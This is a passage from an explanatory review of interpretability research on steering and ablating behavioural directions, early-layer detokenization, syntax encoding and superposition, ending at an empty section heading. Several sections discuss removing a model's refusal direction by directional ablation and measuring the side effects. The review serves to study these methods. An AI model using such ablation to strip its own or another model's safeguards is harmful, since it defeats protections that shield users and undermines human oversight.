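# Behavioural directions and basic language processing in the early layers of language models

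## Layers, directions and ablation

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Companies train these models further to turn them into chat assistants, which learn behaviours such as refusing certain requests, keeping to a persona and writing in a certain style. Researchers can often find such a behaviour inside the model as a direction, a fixed pattern across the model's internal numbers that grows stronger or weaker along with the behaviour. They can then strengthen, weaken or remove the behaviour with simple arithmetic on the pattern. Removing a behaviour sometimes harms other abilities. For example, a model that no longer refuses may also do worse at arithmetic or plain English. One explanation is that the direction overlaps with patterns the model needs for ordinary language. Researchers disagree about how much of that overlap is in the early layers, where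 the model first assembles words from raw text.

### From prompt to prediction

A tokenizer cuts a request such as "List three benefits that yoga has on physical health" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Among the open models in Raj (2026), *How Far Can You Steer?*, Llama 2 7B Chat uses 4,096 numbers per token and has 32 layers, while Qwen2.5 7B uses 3,584 and has 28. The early layers are roughly the first third of the stack, or the first ten or eleven layers in Llama 2, though studies differ on where they end.

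Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running list for each token the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, in two steps. An attention block copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, so that the vector at the end of the yoga prompt can come to hold the fact that the user wants a list. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then works on each token's vector separately. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, MLP blocks often transform features and retrieve facts. Writing h for the vector at one token, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, one layer computes:

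h′ = h + Attention(h, earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

A token's vector at any depth is its embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

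Activations are the numbers a model computes for a particular prompt, while weights are the numbers fixed in training that make up the blocks. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. They saw hints that some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) and some MLP neurons do this. An edit at layer 5 therefore changes the input to every later layer, while an edit at layer 25 does not affect the first 24.

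Rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that use it, would not change the model's output. No single coordinate is therefore special, so researchers look for directions in the space. A model may hold more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition.

### Finding a direction and changing it

The usual way to find a behavioural direction is to subtract the average activations over one set of prompts from the average over another, a method called difference-in-means. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used harmful and harmless instructions as the two sets.

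Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions. At some layer, the average activation is (4, 5, 2) over prompts the model refuses and (1, 1, 2) over prompts it answers. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h → h + αr

With α = 5, an activation at (1, 1, 2), the average for answered prompts, moves to (4, 5, 2), the average for refused prompts. When Arditi and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 7B toward refusal on the yoga prompt, the model declined to list any benefits and warned that yoga could be dangerous.

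The same α can make a small relative change at one layer and a large one at another, because the typical length of the residual vector changes with depth. Raj therefore reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical residual length at that layer. Any comparison of early and late edits needs a similar correction.

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With r at length one:

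h → h − (r·h)r

For r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (5, 5, 2), the dot product r·h is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the part of h along r is 7r = (4.2, 5.6, 0). Subtracting it from h leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose dot product with r is zero.

Suppose the later layers also rely on a second direction, w = (1, 0, 0), which marks plural nouns. The overlap of r and w, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.6. The ablation reduces the activation's component along w from 5 to 0.8. The third coordinate, at right angles to r, stays at 2. In general, the component along w changes by −(r·h)(r·w), so the loss depends on both the overlap and the activation's original component along r.

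Ablation can distort even an activation that has nothing to do with refusal. The vector (1, 0, 0) contains only the plural marker, but its component along r is 0.6, so ablation reduces its plural reading from 1 to 0.64. If that component were 0.1, the reading would fall only to 0.99.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats adding directions as a test of whether they are sufficient to produce a behaviour. Ablating them gives evidence on whether they are necessary for it. Neither operation shows which layers matter unless the experimenter varies the layers at which it is applied. Arditi and colleagues ablated a direction at all layers at once, which can show that the direction is necessary somewhere in the model but can't identify the layers involved.

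### Information present and information used

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on the activations at one layer to predict some property of the prompt. If it succeeds on new prompts, information about that property can be decoded from that layer's activations. Barez and colleagues recommend a check introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, in which researchers also train the same probe on random labels and count only the margin by which it does better on the real ones. Even a large margin doesn't show whether later layers use the information, but researchers can test this with an intervention such as steering or ablation.

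*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a good probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B and found that most of the features closest to it were not those to which the model's own True/False answer was most sensitive. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a trained tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The study ranked them by how closely they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing a matched set that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. These results cover one model on one narrow task.

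*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers (image models with the same general design as language models) that had learned to count objects. Probes read the count accurately from object tokens in the final layer, but swapping in activations from another image there no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers such swaps did change the answer, although probes could recover little of the count. Probe accuracy at a given layer is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit there will work.

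Even if ablation changes nothing, the model may have used the information and held a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn. Later layers can also undo an edit. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at a single layer faded within a few layers and did not change the output, which the study attributes to self-repair. Steering over a range of layers did change it. A weak effect from one early-layer edit could therefore mean that the direction does little there, or that some twenty later layers compensated. A strong effect is better evidence, though the added vector may have changed several features at once. Finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out others.

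### Measuring the damage

Collateral damage is any change an edit makes to fluency, knowledge or behaviour other than the one targeted. Researchers mostly track it with four measures.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the next-token probabilities of the original model, p, with those of the edited one, q. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, and is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the original model gives two possible first words 90% and 10%, and the edited model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04. Researchers usually measure it on harmless prompts, where removing refusal should not change the output. When choosing among candidate directions, Arditi and colleagues computed it only at the last token of the prompt, so a reply that started well but became incoherent forty words later would have passed. Averaging over more tokens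 can also mislead. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed configurations and found that the same average KL meant fewer changed token choices on maths problems than on natural text, because a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence in the maths problems.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Researchers normally compute perplexity on text the model didn't write, so it can miss faults in the model's own writing. Some chat models do badly on raw web text even when unedited, so Arditi and colleagues also measured cross-entropy on instruction-and-answer data and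 on replies the unedited models had written. Steering can also change the length of replies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering toward compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strength.

Benchmark scores cover only what the benchmarks test. Raj chose steering strengths meant to lower scores by no more than three percentage points on any of three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing plausible endings). The same settings raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.63% on average and cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, by 10.24 points. The GSM8K figure is uncertain because Raj used only 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 separate drops were clearly distinguishable from noise, but it suggests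 that checking multiple-choice scores alone could miss damage to other abilities. An unchanged score can also hide changed answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, counts "flips" from right to wrong and from wrong to right, which can cancel out in the total.

The fourth measure is a judge, often another language model, that grades replies for coherence or for particular behaviours. The judge can be wrong, and Raj did not check it against human raters. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, had a second model from a different family re-score part of their data and got a rank correlation of 0.93. This suggests that the scores don't depend on one judge's quirks, but both models could still make the same mistakes. The worst failures may also be excluded before judging. Raj dropped 12 of 288 matched sets of replies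 because at least one reply in each never ended.

Studies define "coherence" differently. For Tiwari and colleagues, it meant only that the model answered True or False. Arditi and colleagues considered every coherence metric they used flawed in some way, so they reported several. An edit can also leave a model fluent and knowledgeable but change other behaviours. Across 67 behaviours in three models, Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour significantly shifted another in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested.

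### Three meanings of shared structure

Researchers who write that a behaviour "shares structure" with basic language processing may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest claim about behavioural directions and basic language processing is that both happen in the same layer. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions can carry a lot of information at once. Elhage and colleagues note that attention heads, which typically work in 64 or 128 dimensions, can easily write to separate parts of the stream and never interact. Ablating one direction in a layer therefore need not harm both functions, even though deleting the whole layer would.

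A stronger claim is that the two directions are not orthogonal, as with r and the plural marker. Ablating r then also removes part of the plural marker, which does damage if later layers use that marker. A cosine alone gives only the angle between the directions, so, like a probe, it cannot show whether later layers use the marker.

Two behaviours can also depend on the same attention heads and MLP blocks, and so on the same weights, even when their directions are far apart. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained refusal vectors by three different methods in two small models. The vectors had pairwise cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the circuits that carried their effects (the sets of connections between blocks that mattered) overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, whereas a random circuit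 of twice the size recovered less than a tenth of the effect. However, all three vectors targeted refusal, so the result does not show that refusal and ordinary grammar share components. It also does not cover the early layers, because Cheng and colleagues traced only connections from the steered layer onward.

It is an open question which of these makes a behaviour hard to remove without wider damage, and at what depth. If the behaviour and the language processing only share a layer, the behaviour should be removable without harming the language processing. If overlapping directions cause the damage, it should grow with the overlap, and a better-chosen direction or a different layer should avoid much of it. If the behaviour and the language processing depend on the same weights, refining the direction may not help much. An explanation based on the early layers also needs evidence that an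 edit of the same relative size does more harm there than in the middle of the model.

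## What the early layers do with text

The embedding table holds one vector per token, but a tokenizer often splits a word into several tokens. GPT-2, for example, can receive "Libertarian" as "Liber" and "tarian", and neither token's vector represents the whole word. The model has to build a vector for the word before later layers can make much use of it. Researchers call this step detokenization, and it happens mostly in the early layers. The model builds the vector at the word's last token, because attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

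### How two fragments become a word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied the process in Llama 2 7B using words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. They split each word by hand and ran the model on both the split and intact versions, with the intact word as the reference. Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the vector at the last fragment and the vector of the intact word, both taken just before the final layer.

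The model treats some split words much like the intact word, but not others. After "ad|vanced", it predicts almost the same continuations as after "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had started a new word (draft, diet). The model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

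To find the components responsible, Busigin and Pinter compared pairs such as "po|or", which scores 0.91, and "err|or", which scores 0.48. Both end in "or", so the last position starts with the same embedding in each run and can differ only through what attention brings from the first fragment. They copied the output of one attention block at that position from the "poor" run into the "error" run and let the model finish. The final vector moved toward "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) closed 53% of the gap between the failed and the successful run, more than any other single component. As a control, they made the same swap in ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", which contain no word to assemble. This closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

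The reverse test uses "folder" and "food", both split after "fo", so the first fragment is the same in both runs. Attention delivers nearly the same vector in each, and copying it closes 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the layer-1 MLP closes 53%. So the layer processes "po|or" in two steps, first attention and then the MLP.

Three heads carry most of the attention signal, and their output has an average cosine of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word. The MLP combines this weak signal with the local embedding of "or" to produce a representation that later layers can treat as "poor".

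Attention also has to pick out the right fragments. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, explained part of this from GPT-2's weights alone, without running any text through the model. GPT-2 adds a position vector p to each token embedding e, so the first layer's attention score between a token i and an earlier token j expands into a sum of terms. Leaving out the scaling factors, the two that matter most here are:

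score(i, j) = e_i W e_j + p_i W p_j + …

The first term depends only on the identities of the two tokens. When the current token is "tarian", one head's first term is higher for "Liber" than for any other token in the vocabulary. The second term depends only on position and, together with another position term, favours nearby tokens. A word fragment therefore attends most to nearby tokens that are likely to form a word with it.

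### Breaking the word

Earlier ablations had shown that the MLP step matters for more than the shape of the vector. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" in Llama 2 7B. At the last fragment, they deleted the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, which meant editing only about 5% of the layers. They could recover the whole word from the fragment's vector 85% of the time before the deletion and 18% afterwards. Deleting the same number of MLP outputs at random had little or no effect. The test is slightly circular, because they chose the outputs that looked like the word and then checked whether the vector still looked like it.

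Their second test avoids the problem. They split countries' names in two and asked the model for the capitals. It answered 88% correctly with no deletions, 74% after random deletions and 41% after deletions aimed at the country's name. Much of the model's knowledge of capitals became unusable, though nobody had edited it, because the model could no longer put the country's name together. Editing a behaviour could cause similar damage if it removed part of the signal that joins fragments.

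The two teams disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving the word from a stored inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the layer-1 MLP by factors from 0 to 4 and did not find the threshold that a lookup should produce. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as the factor went from 0 to 1, and then declined. If Busigin and Pinter are right, slightly disturbing this step should make the word's representation slightly less accurate, which could easily go undetected on a benchmark.

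The two studies also give different depths for detokenization. Kaplan and colleagues had most success reading multi-token words out of layers 5 to 7, and could not read 23% of those words from any layer. Busigin and Pinter found that the vector after layer 2 already held most of what the model needed to finish a two-fragment word. The difference probably comes from the tests, because a vector can contain enough for later layers to complete the word before it resembles the finished word closely enough for a researcher to decode it. The studies also tested different words. Busigin and Pinter's method needs an intact single-token version of each word for comparison, so it cannot cover rare words, technical terms and most names, which have no such version and depend on detokenization the most.

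### How many layers it takes

Longer words take more layers to process, but the number of layers grows slowly with length. In Llama 2 7B, 80% of the gap is closed by layer 2 for words in two fragments, and by layer 6, about a fifth of the way through the model, for words in six. The middle fragments pass information along in sequence. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found a similar progression, in which models tend to assemble the beginning of a word before the whole.

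The two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, which come from eight families and range from 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Their depth varied with how a model encodes position. The six models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, reached the 80% mark for two-fragment words by layer 3. The five that learn a separate vector for each absolute position reached it between layers 5 and 10. For four-fragment words, Llama 2 7B reached the mark at layer 5 of 32 and GPT-2 XL at layer 17 of 48. BLOOM 7B, which uses a third scheme, reached it at layer 17 of 30, well past the first third of its layers.

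Early layers therefore do different work in different models. One third of the way through its layers, Llama 2 has finished joining the pieces of most of these words, while GPT-2 XL is still joining the pieces of the longer ones. An edit at that depth could therefore disrupt detokenization in GPT-2 XL and miss it in Llama 2. Busigin and Pinter tested only English words.

### Where grammar comes in

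Predicting the next word depends on how the previous words fit together as well as which words they are, and models track both. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, separated sentence structure from meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model with 671 billion parameters. To isolate structure, they averaged the activations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items". Averaging keeps what the sentences share and blurs the rest. To isolate meaning, they averaged the activations of translations of the same sentence into six languages.

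They then measured how much of a sentence's activation, by squared length, lay along each average. The syntactic average accounted for more than the semantic one in the first layers and less in the middle layers, though even there the two together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length. A second measure, which compared sentences' neighbours in activation space, gave similar results. Sentences with the same structure had similar neighbours at every depth, whereas paraphrases had neighbours with little similarity in the early layers and a lot in the middle ones.

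Acevedo and colleagues also removed each average from the sentence vectors. They used the same projection as directional ablation, but with a direction that differs from sentence to sentence. They then tested whether a linear classifier could identify a sentence's part-of-speech sequence from the resulting vector, and whether the sentence's true paraphrase was among its three nearest candidates.

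| Average removed | Part-of-speech accuracy | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Semantic | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntactic | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Semantic, from an unrelated sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Syntactic, from an unrelated structure | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Removing the syntactic average almost eliminated the structural information and slightly improved paraphrase matching. Removing the semantic average made the matching worse but did not affect the structural information. A linear edit can therefore reduce either kind of information without reducing the other, even though both are in the residual stream.

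The separation is only partial. On the neighbour measure, removing syntax reduced the similarity between paraphrases, most strongly in the middle layers. Each figure in the table comes from whichever layer scored best, so the table doesn't show how the early layers in particular behave. Acevedo and colleagues did not have the model generate text after an ablation, so it is unclear how much the ablation would have degraded its output.

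Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested how changing some MLP neurons affects a model's behaviour on grammar tests. Each MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function, which in recent models lets part of a negative sum through. Kong and colleagues picked the 1% of neurons in each layer whose sums had the least bell-shaped distribution over ordinary text, and set only the negative sums of those neurons to zero. Each test paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

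Applying the edit in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on one of these tests, Targeted Syntactic Evaluation, from 84.4% to 55.2%, and on BLiMP, a broader test, from 81.2% to 77.5%. As a control, Kong and colleagues applied the same edit to the 40% of neurons with the most bell-shaped sums. This raised perplexity by a similar amount but left grammar intact, at 85.9% and 81.5%. The control did more harm on eight benchmarks of reasoning, reading and knowledge, lowering scores by about 11 points on average, compared with about 4 for the selected neurons. Edits that raise perplexity by similar amounts can therefore damage quite different abilities. The contrast was weaker in Qwen3 8B, where editing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on Targeted Syntactic Evaluation by 6 points and the control lowered it by 2, while the average losses on the other benchmarks were about equal.

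Kong and colleagues divided the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B into eight groups of four and edited one group at a time. Editing the early groups raised errors the most, and editing later groups had much weaker effects. Editing the first four layers alone raised errors by 20% on words like "ever", which need a negative context ("No student has ever…"). On BLiMP, the largest increases were in subject–verb agreement and in ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader must fill in. Errors grew steadily when the edit was extended to more groups.

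Kong and colleagues' results are good evidence that grammar depends on a small set of early neurons, but weaker evidence that early layers are fragile in general. An error in the first four layers passes through 28 more, and the perplexity-matched control was applied to all layers together, so it does not separate the effect of these neurons' function from the effect of their position. The edited neurons were also chosen for their unusual behaviour, and a refusal direction might not affect them at all.

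### Language neurons and reasoning neurons

If early layers prepare text for everything that follows, their neurons should be used more for language than for any particular kind of reasoning. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters use for 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of paired prompts that differed in one detail and had different answers, such as "the key is" and "the keys are".

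They scored every MLP neuron by how much its activation changed between the two prompts, multiplied by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron:

score = (z_original − z_alternative) × gradient

For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons. In all four domains, most of these were in the middle and late layers, where the domains used largely separate neurons. According to the caption of the chart of neurons by depth, the only ones in the early layers were language neurons. The main text makes a weaker claim, that there is a "substantial presence" of them there.

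Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with their values from the alternative prompt and measured accuracy on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Drop on tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
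| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Without the neurons in the language row, the models made mistakes in syntax and word forms but mostly kept their ability to reason. This is surprising if one expects damage to early language processing to spread to everything else. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average value gave similar results, so the choice of replacement value does not explain the pattern.

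The scoring method may explain part of this result. A neuron that responds identically to both prompts scores zero, however important it is, so the method finds neurons that make specific distinctions, such as singular from plural, and can miss neurons that support the processing of all text. Kaplan and colleagues' result on capitals shows that damage to basic word assembly can also impair knowledge. Losing a grammatical distinction may harm other tasks much less than losing the word itself. None of the 46 tasks involved refusal, persona or style, so the study cannot show whether neurons for those behaviours are also missing from the early layers.

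### The 2024 stages and the layer-deletion tests

Much of this work builds on a proposal that is now mainly of historical interest. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, suggested that models process text in four stages:

1. Detokenization: the first layers combine nearby tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the next layers build up features of the text, such as facts about the things it mentions, without yet moving far toward a prediction.
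3. Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many neurons together raise the probability of plausible next tokens.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove features the model no longer needs and adjust its confidence.

The proposal came from experiments that deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In most cases, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm. Without the first layer, however, the models predicted very poorly and spread probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers also severely damaged Pythia's predictions, but did much less damage to GPT-2's.

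Lad and colleagues concluded that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding table. This limits what we can infer about early layers in general from the deletion results, because the catastrophic loss of performance came from deleting that one layer, not from deleting layers throughout the first third of the model. Deleting a layer also removes everything it contributes and gives the next layer an input unlike any in training, whereas ablating a direction removes one component out of thousands. Lad and colleagues also warned that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that averages over many tokens can hide how a model treats particular kinds of token.

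Later studies partly support this. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), skipping the first layer of an audio language model lowered accuracy by 65 points on 40 clips, while skipping any interior layer lowered it by at most 10. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) seems to conflict with this result, because skipping middle layers disturbed the later layers more than skipping outer ones did. But it measured changes in what later layers computed during reasoning, not accuracy, and a model can reach the same answer through different computations.

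The stages also seem less strictly ordered than they once did. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers already rank common tokens as the most likely to come next, a statistical guess made before the model has used much context. Later layers replace many of these guesses. Models settle easy predictions, such as function words, early and use more of their layers for content words, facts and reasoning. Editing an early layer could therefore affect a rough prediction of the next token as well as how the model processes the prompt.

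### What a direction at this depth can represent

A direction in the early layers can carry information about words. Busigin and Pinter found one by difference-in-means, the method that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. They took activations after layer 2 of Llama 2 7B and subtracted the average for failed splits from the average for successful ones. For isolated words, the direction correctly ranked a random pair of one successful and one failed split 94% of the time. A direction fitted to words inside Wikipedia sentences reached 97%, and accuracy fell to chance when the labels were shuffled. The direction from isolated words also worked on new words in sentences at the same layer. It worked less well deeper in the model, where the vector had taken in more context, so a direction found at layer 2 may represent something else, or very little, at layer 15.

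Directions at this depth can also represent sentence structure, which is already prominent in the first layers of DeepSeek-V3. The meaning of a whole sentence is mostly absent there, judging by how little the representations of paraphrases resemble each other. Many behaviours depend on that meaning. For example, a model that answers "How do I kill a Python process?" but refuses "How do I kill my neighbour?" has to combine "kill" with what follows it.

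A difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts at layer 3 could separate the two sets well, because harmful prompts tend to use different words and sentence patterns. But the direction would probably represent vocabulary and phrasing more than refusal, and ablating it would remove information the model needs to process ordinary text. Behaviours that show in single words may be an exception. A slur can mark a prompt as offensive without any context, and formal and casual writing differ in vocabulary, so some signals relevant to refusal or style could be available within a few layers. None of these studies tested this directly.

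## How features share space: superposition and word embeddings

Ablating a direction also removes part of any feature that overlaps with it, so the damage depends on how the model arranges its features in the residual stream. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents as a direction, such as "plural noun" or "written in French". A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model may need to represent far more features than that.

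### Why rare features can share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data to find out when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each input x is a list of feature values, many of them zero and the rest between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to restore it:

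h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature, b is a list of offsets that the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The opposite pairs and the pentagon are both examples of superposition.

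The pentagon shows the drawback of superposition. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Measuring along its own direction gives 1, but measuring along its two neighbours gives 0.31 and along the other two gives −0.81, although none of those four features is present. These false readings are called interference. ReLU removes the negative readings, a small negative offset removes the 0.31s, and slightly larger weights compensate for what the offset subtracts from feature 1. The network can therefore restore the input almost perfectly.

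If features 1 and 3 are active together, each lowers the other's reading by 0.81, so both read only 0.19. Feature 2 is absent but lies between them and reads 0.62, so the network would reconstruct the wrong input.

Such collisions are rare if the features are rare. If two unrelated features each occur on one token in a thousand, they occur together on one token in a million. As *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains, the benefit of storing a feature grows in proportion to its frequency p, but the chance of a collision grows with p². For rare features, the benefit easily outweighs the occasional error. Features that never occur together, such as different phrases at the same position, can share dimensions without colliding.

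Large models also have many more dimensions than the toy networks. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the cosines between them can be far smaller than the pentagon's. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their result would carry over to real networks, but the basic arithmetic of overlapping directions still applies, and it gives an estimate of how much damage an ablation should do.

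### The cost of removing one direction

Let u be a direction of length one and h an activation. Directional ablation subtracts (u·h)u from h, a change whose squared length is (u·h)². The average of this over many tokens is:

E[(u·h)²] = uᵀ E[hhᵀ] u = uᵀ(Σ + μμᵀ)u = uᵀΣu + (u·μ)²

Here E is the average, μ is the mean activation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The first term, uᵀΣu, is the variance of the activations along u, and the second, (u·μ)², is the squared component of the mean along u. An ablation therefore makes a large change if the activations vary widely along u or if their mean has a large component along u.

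How much signal a feature loses under ablation depends on the cosine c between its direction f (also of length one) and u. If an activation contains only this feature, with strength a, ablation leaves a(f − cu). The component of this vector along f is a(1 − c²), so the feature keeps a fraction 1 − c² of its signal. The plural marker in the earlier example had a cosine of 0.6 with the refusal direction, so it kept 0.64 of its signal.

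At c = 0.3, the feature loses 9%. That could matter if later layers depend on its precise value, but the model would become worse at language in general only if many features lost that much.

The loss is far smaller if u and f are unrelated. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosines between f and any 4,096 axes at right angles to one another add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096. A random direction is equally likely to lie near any of these axes, so its expected squared cosine with f is also 1/4,096, and the expected loss is about 0.02%. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) derives a more general form of this rule: the component of a random unit vector along a fixed vector has a variance equal to the fixed vector's squared length divided by the number of dimensions.

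The typical cosine in this case is 1/64, or about 0.016. It need not be much larger when there are more features than dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that typical overlaps between strongly represented features shrink as 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. Some arrangements keep overlaps this small for about m²/2 features, or more than eight million in 4,096 dimensions.

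Three complications make little difference to this estimate:

- Some features will be unlucky. Among a million random directions, the one closest to u would have a cosine of about 0.08 and lose about 0.6%.
- Ablation also changes a feature's reading by removing what the rest of the activation had along u. For an activation of length 100, a random u removes a component of about 1.6, which shifts the reading of another random feature by about 0.02.
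- Researchers often ablate a direction at every layer. Even if each of 32 layers cost a feature another 0.02%, the total would be under 1%.

Random interference is therefore too small to explain why removing one direction would make a model worse at arithmetic or plain English. If overlap is the cause, the direction must either lie close to many features the model needs or have a large component along the mean.

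### Features that occur together

The estimate for random directions assumes that a model places its features without regard to their meaning, but results from the toy networks suggested otherwise. When features always occurred together, the networks placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not. With even less room, they merged the features into one.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the toy experiment with real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the" and "of", and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines. They then trained a network of the same design to compress and restore these lists. Related words ended up close together, and the months of the year formed a circle.

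Interference between words that occur together can help. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas" when "Christmas" is probably present too. The network relied heavily on this interference for words related to the Beatles. It reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in real passages, but almost not at all when each word appeared alone. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction.

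When interference is helpful, ablation weakens a feature's reading more than 1 − c² suggests. Suppose two features have directions f and u, with a cosine of 0.3. When both are active at strength 1, the reading along f is 1.3, because u adds 0.3. Ablating u removes that 0.3 and 9% of f's own signal, so the reading falls by 30%, to 0.91. In general, when two features are equally active, ablating one reduces the other's reading by a fraction c instead of c². Whether this loss matters depends on whether later layers rely on the ablated feature's contribution, as the network did with "Beatles", or treat it as noise.

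The clusters were clearest when Prieto and colleagues compressed the words into 200 dimensions. They weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models. In both toy studies, related features overlapped when dimensions were limited, and the newer study shows that weight decay can have the same effect. Its networks ignored word order and were not trained to predict text, so it shows why a language model might have such overlaps, but not how large they are.

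### Side effects of moving a word

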